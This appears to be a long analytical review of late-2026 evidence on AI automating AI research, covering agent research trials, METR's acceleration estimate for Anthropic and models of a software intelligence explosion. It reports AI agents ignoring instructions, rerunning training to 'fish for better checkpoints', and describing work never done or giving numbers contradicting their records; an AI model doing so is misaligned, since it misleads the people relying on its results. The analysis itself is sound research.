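In the personality project, the agent set aside 42 hours to explore several methods but settled on one after five, when a quick test gave some positive results. In the other project, the agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, based mostly on small tests with artificial data. It then spent the remaining days arguing that the kind of detector requested could not exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

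The agents sent their drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They also ignored instructions about how long to explore and how long the paper could be. Kirgis and colleagues identify five faults: poor judgement of what makes research publishable, uncreative responses to problems, failure to back out of dead ends, poor awareness of time and money, and gradual neglect of instructions.

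Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had their own preferred approach to the question. Several members of the core team are also known for doubting that recursive self-improvement will soon lead to runaway superintelligence, and they acknowledge this could have affected the design. Some experts thought the harness was partly to blame, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a translation of a report in *Nature*. A bug in the harness forced 14 resets in the tables project, and each reset erased some of the agent's memory of the work. To check whether the harness was at fault, the team repeated the project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness. That agent found real data to work with, but used up its $3,000 in just over two days and produced nothing new.

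The team plans more shadow evaluations with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises the closest later test so far, which Epoch AI ran. Epoch AI gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a training technique, and compared the results with a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved about 15% of the human technique's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved none. GPT-6 Astra scored higher, but it had probably memorised the paper. The test again covers only one research problem. Fable 5's result may also understate what Anthropic's own staff can use, because Anthropic deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research.

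AI agents have also failed when people chose the research direction for them. For *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), scientists at American national laboratories supplied the direction and the conditions a good follow-up paper had to meet. Nine frontier agents wrote 135 papers in fields such as quantum computing and materials science, and none met all the conditions. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

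### Choosing the question

Deciding which question to ask is harder to test, because there is no agreed right answer. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and judged more than 90,000 of their proposals against papers that the same research communities published in 2026. The models reached only 18% of the human level at matching the ideas in those papers. A low score could reflect originality, but the proposals that matched no human paper did worst when experts compared proposals without knowing who had written them.

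Kanke tested AI models' research ideas by running the experiments instead of comparing them with other people's. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, each read seven recent papers on language models and proposed cheap follow-up experiments, which they ranked by promise. Other agents then carried out nearly all of the 415 proposals, and AI reviewers judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious. The models often had the same idea, and on one paper the four larger models all began with the same check of its main argument, whether they worked alone or as a team. The models' top-ranked experiments were the most valuable more often than random picks would have been. But Kanke found no evidence that ranking worked better than taking the first experiment the model wrote down.

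In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) more clearly separates choosing a question from designing a study to answer it. Graders compared AI proposals with condensed versions of highly cited papers by the political economist James Snyder, without knowing which was which. They preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time, but preferred the designs of nearly all the 2026 models to his. They still mostly preferred Snyder's questions. However, the human graders didn't agree with one another about which questions were good, so it is unclear what a model would have to learn to choose better ones.

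In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) gave models a project's results and asked them to choose between two possible directions for further work. In some cases, models consistently rejected the direction the project's authors had recommended, and different models shared some of these preferences. The models may have bad taste, or the project's authors may have been wrong.

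Hall and Myers also cite a more favourable assessment of AI research, which a group called P-Zero made in October. P-Zero rates AI's "experimental research taste" above a human expert's and estimates that the ability has doubled every three months since December 2025. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the weaker results, since a model may become very good at choosing experiments for a given problem before it is any good at choosing the problem.

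### Inspiration and perspiration

People who accept this evidence still disagree about how much it matters. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Ball imagines a company with 1,000 technical staff, of whom 800 look for small gains within the current way of building AI and 200 look for an entirely new one. He thinks models can already automate large parts of both jobs, but often fail completely at producing interesting hypotheses. If he is right, AI will take over the routine work first, and progress will be limited by the supply of good ideas.

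In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) expect agents to make fast progress on tasks with a clear measure of success, such as making existing systems cheaper to run, but don't think this will lead to broad self-improvement. They concede that nobody yet knows whether broad self-improvement requires the open-ended research they tested.

Anthropic thinks most of the work that matters is routine. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Anthropic cites Edison's remark that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration, and argues that AI is automating the perspiration. Even if Claude never learns to judge which research is worth doing, people could spend nearly all their time choosing research directions.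 If this takes 5% of a researcher's time today and AI does everything else, one researcher could direct up to 20 times as many projects.

The factor of 20 is an upper limit, because more projects also mean more results to interpret and more ideas to choose between. Anthropic says its staff already have far more ideas than they can pursue. Incremental work also needs taste. Ana and Ben both made only small improvements, but Ben made twice as many because his choices were better. The rarity of breakthroughs may show that AI can make progress without genius, but it doesn't show that the choice of ordinary experiments is unimportant.

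Anthropic also argues that taste may be one more skill that models lack for a while and then learn, as they learned to explain jokes. The results on study design in political science and the rise from 51% to 64% both fit this pattern. Pan and colleagues also trained taste directly. They told one model how each fork had turned out and had it explain the better choice, then trained another model on its reasoning. The trained model made better decisions on new tasks and solved more software problems.

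This method needs a record of what happened after each choice. Companies have plenty of records for small experiments but few for large decisions, such as which research programme to fund for a year, and they rarely find out what the alternative would have achieved. Models will therefore probably learn to choose experiments long before they learn to choose research programmes. Anthropic acknowledges that a great researcher's judgement might not come from more computing power and data. In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026), Zitong Yang, interviewed shortly before joining OpenAI, says the main gap is verification, because an AI that can't tell whether its own result is good may get stuck after a single round.

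### Replacing taste with more experiments

An AI agent that is poor at choosing experiments can make up for it by running more of them. If one in 50 of its experiments succeeds, it needs ten times as many as a researcher who succeeds one time in five to find the same number of improvements. This is feasible when a test takes a few minutes and costs a few cents, which is why systems such as AlphaEvolve can succeed even though most of their suggestions are useless. The extra experiments become a serious obstacle when each one occupies thousands of chips for weeks.

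Tests that take little time and compute also cause trouble if they are unreliable. Suppose an agent tests 1,000 ideas, of which ten really work, and the test passes 80% of the good ideas and 5% of the bad ones. About 8 good ideas and 50 bad ones will pass, so only 14% of the apparent successes are real. If the agent had better taste and 100 of its 1,000 ideas worked, about 64% of the apparent successes would be real. The agent can fix much of this by retesting the 58 apparent successes, which takes little extra time and compute and would leave about 6 good ideas and 2 or 3 bad ones.

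Repetition helps only if the agent uses it to check its results. In Epoch AI's test, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol reran nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Fable 5 said it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The best of 20 identical runs will typically score nearly two standard deviations above the average by luck alone. Owen and Bye had to check all the results themselves, so the extra experiments created more work for people with judgement.

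More tests also can't correct an error that all of them share. A training method may work every time on small models and fail on large ones, as did the method that Anthropic's agents found for weak-to-strong supervision. More tests can't show that a score was worth raising, either. A company can try a thousand changes on small models but can rarely afford to repeat the main training run, so someone has to decide which of the successful changes to trust.

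## How much AI is speeding up AI progress

Even if people continue to choose what to research, AI could help them build better models much sooner. Premise 4 of the bootstrap argument is that automating the work speeds up overall AI progress. To test this premise, we need to separate three quantities that people often confuse. Activity is how much code, how many experiments or how many hours of agent work a company produces. Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it. Acceleration of progress is how many times faster model capabilities improve than before. In the same year, a company could write eight times as much code, get three times as much research done and improve its models 1.5 times as fast.

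### Amdahl's law

Suppose a research project takes ten days, and AI makes nine days' worth of the work ten times as fast. Those nine days shrink to 0.9, but the tenth day still takes a day. The project now takes 1.9 days, so it goes 5.3 times as fast, not ten. This is Amdahl's law, after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who pointed out in 1967 that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that can use them. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, then:

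overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Overall speed-up if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

The right-hand column shows why the remaining human work matters so much. Once AI does its share instantly, making it better at that share saves no more time. In the ten-day project, the day of work that AI could not speed up was originally a tenth of the total and is now more than half. OpenAI expects that the tasks hardest to automate at its own laboratory will likewise take up more of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

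Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. In practice, they do more of whatever has become quicker to do. An Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. If some of the extra experiments succeed, the gain can be larger than the formula predicts. But each extra experiment also needs chips and someone to interpret the result.

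### Code, agent hours and experiments

Activity is the easiest thing to measure. The number of lines of code each Anthropic engineer merged into the company's shared code per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code, and by the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer was merging eight times as much as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026.

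Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Its staff do not earn more for writing more lines, so they have little reason to inflate the count. But some of the new code is for exploratory tools and long-postponed repairs that nobody would have bothered with before, and each line of it counts as much as a line that improves the next model. The count also doesn't measure quality. Until late 2025, many employees thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues', though they now rate the two about equal.

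By OpenAI's count, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August, up from less than one before June. A workday here is eight hours, so, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains, agents ran for 24.8 hours for each day that a person worked, often several at a time. The figure measures running time rather than results, so an agent that spends eight hours on a failed attempt adds as much to the count as one that finishes a week's work in that time.

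The number of experiments is a closer measure of research progress than the amount of code or running time. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. But OpenAI's supply of chips also grew a lot over that period, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

Researchers at OpenAI now post fewer requests for help in one of the main internal support channels, and the company knows of no other human-run channel that the requests have moved to. One team has stopped holding office hours for people whose experiments don't work. AI agents seem to have removed a delay in getting help, although nobody has measured how much of a researcher's week it used to take.

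### How much faster researchers work

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers did some of their tasks with AI tools and some without. They took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had cut their time by 20%. AI-assisted tasks therefore took about one and a half times as long as the developers thought (1.19 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 1.5). The trial is now out of date as a measure of coding agents. Data METR published in February 2026 suggested that AI cut task times by about 18% for returning developers and 4% for newly recruited ones. Both figures are probably underestimates, and the models have improved greatly since. But the trial is still a good reason to be cautious about surveys in which people estimate how much AI speeds them up.

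In a March 2026 survey, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about 4 times. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, so it left out the optional work that inflates counts of code written. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. If its staff misjudged their speed as badly as the developers in the trial, a reported fourfold increase would be about 2.7 times, though there is no reason to expect exactly the same error.

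METR had already criticised an earlier survey that Anthropic used to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate the company's research. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence either way, because it had too few respondents, too few answer options and a poorly framed question. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

Estimates of how much AI helps also depend on whether they measure speed or value. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but said their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Both answers can be right, because someone who can produce a chart in a third of the time may make three charts, and the second and third are usually worth less than the first.

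The bootstrap argument depends on a stricter measure of uplift than either of these. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, defines it with a thought experiment. AI gives Anthropic a fourfold uplift if the company would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having no AI but technical staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful. A person who codes ten times as fast but spends half the day on other things has an uplift of less than 2 by this standard, unless they change how they spend the day.

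Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the uplift without surveys, using the eightfold increase in Anthropic's code. Suppose a researcher used to spend half their time coding, and every piece of research needs a fixed amount of code. Even instant coding could then only double the amount of research and code they produce. Since Anthropic's code grew eightfold, its researchers must be using much more code for each piece of research, presumably because the extra code is useful to them. Kwa tried several standard economic models of this trade-off, and the uplift was above 2 in all of them. In a simple one that gives coding and other work equal weight, it was √8, or about 2.8.

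The calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful now as it was before 2025. If Claude writes twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold and the same simple model gives an uplift of √4, or 2. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. A reader of the forum version of Kwa's note objected that a team might use the extra code to test more ideas and still find good ones about as often as before.

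### METR's assessment of Anthropic

None of this shows how fast the models themselves are improving. The best evidence on that comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on training compute, staff numbers, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. They did not ask to try those models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

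METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. This kind of index estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so that models tested on different benchmarks can be placed on one scale. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. It dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, so it could include models that Anthropic never released.

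Since October 2025 the scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR writes that Anthropic appears to have made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two (quoted in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Including newer, unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a lasting change look more likely. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress has otherwise continued at its old pace.

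The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it covers errors in each model's score but not METR's choice of which models to include. The index also has no natural unit, so the size of a point near the top of the scale depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Different analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most alternatives fit the data about equally well.

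When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. If the first explanation is right, 1.4 is closer to the truth than 1.9.

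METR also based its overall judgement on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It thinks factors other than AI were probably important in late 2025, but attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, a figure it acknowledges is a guess. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed in the main estimate, AI alone would raise the rate of progress to about 1.7 times its old level (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the largest factor.

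Readers cannot check the guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the analysis behind that finding is also secret. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up. That is plausible, but it means the public has to take METR's word on the question that premise 4 depends on.

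An earlier episode suggests that the redactions hide more than weak evidence. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of 2, the threshold in its safety policy. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the threshold.

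The most serious alternative explanation uses only public data. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of notes the blogger began in 2024, responds to METR's report by looking at each company's scores separately. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which use reinforcement learning to work through problems at length before answering. Nobody attributed this to coding agents, which were hardly useful then. Anthropic's rate of improvement shows no such change in 2024 but a similar doubling in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic was later to benefit from reinforcement learning in the same way.

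Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports part of this. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. METR also accepts that other factors probably helped to start Anthropic's acceleration. The disagreement is about what sustains it. OpenAI's scores kept rising at the faster rate without much help from agents, so Anthropic's might too.

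Even if agents were the cause, a second speedup at OpenAI, whose researchers also use them heavily, would not show yet. METR (2026) notes that capabilities are a lagging measure, because they become visible only after a company has trained a model that has them. Until June, OpenAI's agents did fewer hours of work than its people, and a model that benefits fully from the agents' work since then may not have appeared. Nostalgebraist's explanation could therefore still be right, which is a good reason to treat the 80% as much less certain than the acceleration itself.

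### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the rate of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version. The estimate has three steps.

The first step is to separate the gains from better methods from the gains from more chips. Both multiply effective compute, so the doublings from each add up. Suppose a company used to get four doublings a year, two from chips and two from methods. To reach eight while chips still supply two, methods have to supply six, three times as many as before. If methods had already supplied two-thirds of the old total, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, because AI may not be responsible for all of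 the acceleration.

Researchers also need compute for experiments, so more labour does not bring a proportionate increase in discoveries. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally:

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same compute, making discoveries 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. A company that makes discoveries faster also uses up the easy ones faster, so it needs ever more labour to keep up its new pace. Cotra thinks, with a lot of uncertainty, that after several months the uplift may have to be about 10. That is as if every researcher at Anthropic had ten working days for each day that passed outside. Giving each researcher nine assistants would usually add less, because ten people rarely get ten times as much valuable work done as one.

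The result depends heavily on how much AI has sped up progress. The table applies Cotra's first two steps to different interpretations of METR's figures, assuming that chips and methods previously contributed equally.

| Reading of METR's figures | Acceleration due to AI | Speed-up in better methods | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times, 80% of it from AI | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.7 times |
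| 1.9 times, 80% of it from AI | 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 6 times |
| 2 times, all of it from AI | 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |

The choice of a square root matters just as much. A threefold speed-up in discoveries takes 5.2 times the labour if labour has twice the weight of compute, and 27 times if it has half the weight.

Cotra points out that an uplift of 10 is close to what Anthropic's employees report. In informal Slack polls in October, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. They voted with emoji reactions, and METR considered the polls very loose evidence. The developers in METR's trial badly misjudged how AI affected their speed, so the employees' reports add little support for the figure of 10.

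Amdahl's law casts doubt on a tenfold uplift, which is impossible if AI leaves even a tenth of researchers' existing work at its old speed. AI would have to do something like 95% of that work 20 times as fast. Anthropic's staff still choose the research directions and check many of the results, and METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. Researchers can get around the limit to some extent by running many more experiments, if they have enough chips. But if the uplift is nearer 3 or 4, either AI has caused much less than a doubling of progress, or labour matters more for discovery than Cotra assumes.

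Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt, who helped Cotra with the modelling, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. Several forecasters have since shortened their timelines because of METR's result.

### Google DeepMind's different answer

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI was writing most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

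Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the development of Gemini, sounded more enthusiastic a month later. Faisal's *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (2026) reports from the company's podcast that Google DeepMind now lets agents decide how to use some of its computing power on tests for the next Gemini. The company has not said how much, and Kavukcuoglu thinks full recursive self-improvement is still far away. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) summarises another interview, in which he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities.

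His remarks do not have to contradict the October report. The News International describes the process he meant as AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is far short of AI doing so alone. AI can also be a major factor in progress that isn't accelerating. If ideas keep getting harder to find, a company needs more research labour every year to improve at the same rate, and agents may now supply much of the increase. The index would then rise at a steady rate that would slow without AI's help. More frequent releases are also weak evidence of acceleration, since a company can release models more often with a smaller improvement in each.

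Part of the gap between Google DeepMind and Anthropic probably comes from how each measures progress. Acceleration compares a company's current progress with its past progress, and Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was relatively slow. If two companies now gain 20 points a year on the same index, but one used to gain 10 and the other 18, the first has accelerated by a factor of 2 and the second by only 1.1. Google DeepMind and Anthropic also use different indexes, and Anthropic's figure rose when METR added its newest unreleased models.

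The companies may differ as well. Anthropic could have better agents, or researchers who have changed how they work to use them more. Code statistics cannot settle this, because Claude can write 80% of Anthropic's code while people direct nearly all of it, which would look much like Google's 88%. An outside group like METR would need to test each company's internal models on the same benchmarks and dates to tell the two explanations apart.

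Until then, Google DeepMind's steady index is good evidence that handing most of the coding to AI does not by itself double the rate of progress. Anthropic's acceleration is probably real, since nearly all of METR's analyses found some, and AI probably causes part of it. Even a factor of 1.1 would satisfy premise 4 if AI were the cause, but one year's hiring or chip purchases could hide an effect that small.

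## Whether the speed-up feeds on itself

Anthropic may be improving its models about twice as fast as it did before late 2025, but that could be a one-time increase to a new steady pace. Premise 5 of the bootstrap argument requires the gains to compound. Better models have to speed up research, the resulting models have to speed it up again, and this has to continue even as researchers use up the easiest improvements. Economists have a standard equation for weighing the speed-up from better models against the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

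### The law of idea production

The economist Charles Jones proposed the equation in 1995 to describe productivity across a whole economy. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software:

g = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is software efficiency, meaning how much a company's methods get out of a given amount of compute, and g is the rate at which A grows. R is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The two exponents describe what makes research harder:

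- **λ (lambda)** measures the loss from working in parallel. With λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.52 times as fast (2^0.6), because some of them duplicate one another's work.
- **β (beta)** measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts the pace of the same researchers to 71% of what it was (2^−0.5), because they have already found the easier improvements.

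The returns to research, r, are λ divided by β. If efficiency grows at a steady rate, R^λ must grow as fast as A^β, so r also equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If r is 1.4, efficiency doubles 1.4 times each time research effort doubles.

As long as people do the research, progress slows unless a company keeps hiring. With β = 0.5 and a fixed staff, every doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the last. AI changes this because software efficiency also determines how many AI researchers a company can run. If its methods become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies. Once AI does all the research, R grows in proportion to A, and the equation becomes:

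g ∝ A^(λ − β)

Growth now speeds up if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r is above 1. The result would be a software intelligence explosion, in which progress reinforces itself through better software alone while the stock of chips stays fixed. This form of the equation leaves out the chips that experiments need, and a limited supply of them could cap the process.

Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes six months. The table follows three cases from there.

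| λ and β | r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling takes | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) take | Formula reaches infinity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.8 | 7% longer | 11 months | 7 years | Never |
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 3 months | 3.7 years | 7.5 years |
| 1 and 0.5 | 2 | 29% shorter | 8 days | Just under 20 months | About 20 months |

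The last column comes from adding up a series of ever-shorter doubling times. With r = 1.2, the doublings take 6 months, then 5.6, then 5.2 and so on, and the infinite series adds up to about 90 months.

An r of 0.8 still allows a thousandfold gain in seven years, so a loop can have large effects without accelerating. Growth with r = 0.8 also looks much like growth with r = 1.2 at first. Four doublings take about 27 months in the first case and 22 months in the second, so two years of data might not show which is happening.

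r determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.2, r is again 2, but each doubling is only 13% shorter than the last, and the formula reaches infinity in almost four years instead of 20 months.

### Why growth would stop short of infinity

In the case with λ = 1, the twentieth doubling would take about six hours. In that time, a company would have to find an improvement, build it into its models and start using them. It would then have about four hours to do the same for the next doubling.

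Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this delay matters more than the size of the gains. The equation treats progress as continuous, but AI improves in rounds, whose length Ord calls the generation time. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum above zero, only a finite number of rounds can fit into a finite time. Each round adds a finite amount, so efficiency can't become infinite in that time, however fast the gains grow. For efficiency to become infinite by some date, the rounds would have to shrink toward zero quickly enough for infinitely many to fit in before it.

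An agent can already complete a round of self-improvement in seconds by rewriting its own harness, but the harness is only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, and Ord expects the gains from improving it alone to run out quickly. Better pre-training takes months to develop and test. A successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. AI might shorten all of these times, but probably not to zero.

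Growth could still be very fast even if each generation took some minimum time. If every round doubled efficiency and none took less than a month, efficiency in the case with λ = 1 would rise 64-fold in the first 18 months and then double every month, which is a factor of 4,096 a year. By comparison, AI companies have recently raised effective compute roughly 12-fold a year, multiplying it by about 4 through more training compute and by about 3 through better methods.

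Growth would also run into limits. Ord lists the capabilities of silicon chips and neural networks, a lack of training data in many fields, and weaknesses in the AI that starts the process. He thinks growth could plausibly begin at the pace of human research, speed up as AI shortens the rounds, continue at a fast but steady rate once the rounds can't get any shorter, and then level off. If so, the formula could describe the middle of the process well but be wrong about the end.

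### Estimates of r

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from a study of the American economy by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Erdil and colleagues report that American research effort grew by 5.15% a year between 1948 and 2014, while productivity grew by only 1.41% a year. Bloom's central estimate of r is about 0.32, so doubling research effort would raise productivity by only about 25%. If AI research were like this, software progress on fixed chips would slow down sharply.

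Erdil and colleagues doubt how much these data show. Effort and productivity both rose so steadily that 66 years of data are about as useful for separating λ from β as three independent years would be. They could not statistically rule out that λ is zero, which would mean that the number of researchers made no difference. The figure also covers everything from farming to medicine, and software may be quite different.

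They therefore made their own estimates for five kinds of software. SAT solvers, in the table below, are programs that look for a way to satisfy a list of logical conditions. Linear programming finds the best plan within fixed limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule for a fleet of lorries.

| Field | Estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, a chess program | 0.83 | Standard error of 0.15 |
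| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

The ranges are 90% intervals, and only the one for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1. Chess has by far the best data, with 255 measurements of Stockfish's efficiency and a daily count of the tests its developers ran. Its estimate is below 1, but not by enough to rule out a true value of 1. For each of the other four fields, Erdil and colleagues had a single figure for average progress over several years. They measured effort by counting the people who published papers on the subject, so a student's only paper counts as much as a large company's research programme.

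The estimate of r also depends on the method. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its testing by 23%, so dividing the first by the second gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the 0.83 from the full statistical model. Division works only if growth has reached a steady state. If the full model is right, testing that grows by 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year, and Stockfish's developers were still benefiting from easy gains that would not last.

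Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that the returns could well be high enough for progress to accelerate after full automation. The computer vision estimate measures training efficiency, which leaves out part of the benefit of better methods. A company can use them to train a cleverer AI researcher as well as to run more copies of the old one, which is a reason to expect a higher r. They also answer the objection that training runs take too long. Better methods have made training and experiments more efficient in the past, so the rounds could get shorter.

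There is an equally good reason to expect a lower r. AI researchers have had rapidly growing amounts of compute for experiments, and some of their discoveries needed it, so an estimate that counts only people overstates their contribution. Besiroglu, who helped make the estimates in the table, objected to Eth and Davidson's argument, arguing that software progress has tracked hardware growth. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill (2025), finds that accounting for compute cuts the effective returns about threefold, to below 1.

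### How much progress an explosion might bring

Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) models what would happen if AI fully automated AI research. The result depends on how much automation speeds up software progress at the start, the value of r, how much productivity AI researchers lose by working in parallel, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden put those limits at between a million and ten quadrillion times today's efficiency (6 to 16 orders of magnitude). They draw a value for each of the four parameters from a wide range, calculate the result, and repeat this many times to see how often each outcome occurs.

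In a summary for Forethought, the research organisation that published the paper, the authors give about a 60% chance that AI would fit more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. A year of progress here means as much as AI companies have recently gained in a year from chips and methods together, but all of it would have to come from software.

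A large speed-up at the start can compress three years of progress into one even if progress doesn't accelerate afterwards, so the 60% is not the probability that r is above 1. At a factor of 12 a year, three years of progress is a gain of about 1,700 times, or nearly 11 doublings. Methods that improve threefold a year double in efficiency every 7.6 months. If automation made this ten times as fast, the first doubling would take about three weeks. All 11 doublings would take about 6 months with the exponents for r = 1.2 in the earlier table, 8 months with r = 1, and just under 12 months with r = 0.8. The value of r makes much more difference over ten years of progress, which is about 36 doublings.

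Davidson and Houlden warn against putting much faith in the specific numbers, and in the Effective Altruism Forum version they call the model extremely basic. Its weakest part is its estimate of the limits to software. One of them explains on LessWrong that this estimate came from asking various people how far efficiency could improve beyond that of the human brain and how large they guessed the gains would be. He agrees that the range should be much wider, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely. All the odds depend on full automation, which nobody has achieved.

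### How strong the loop is now

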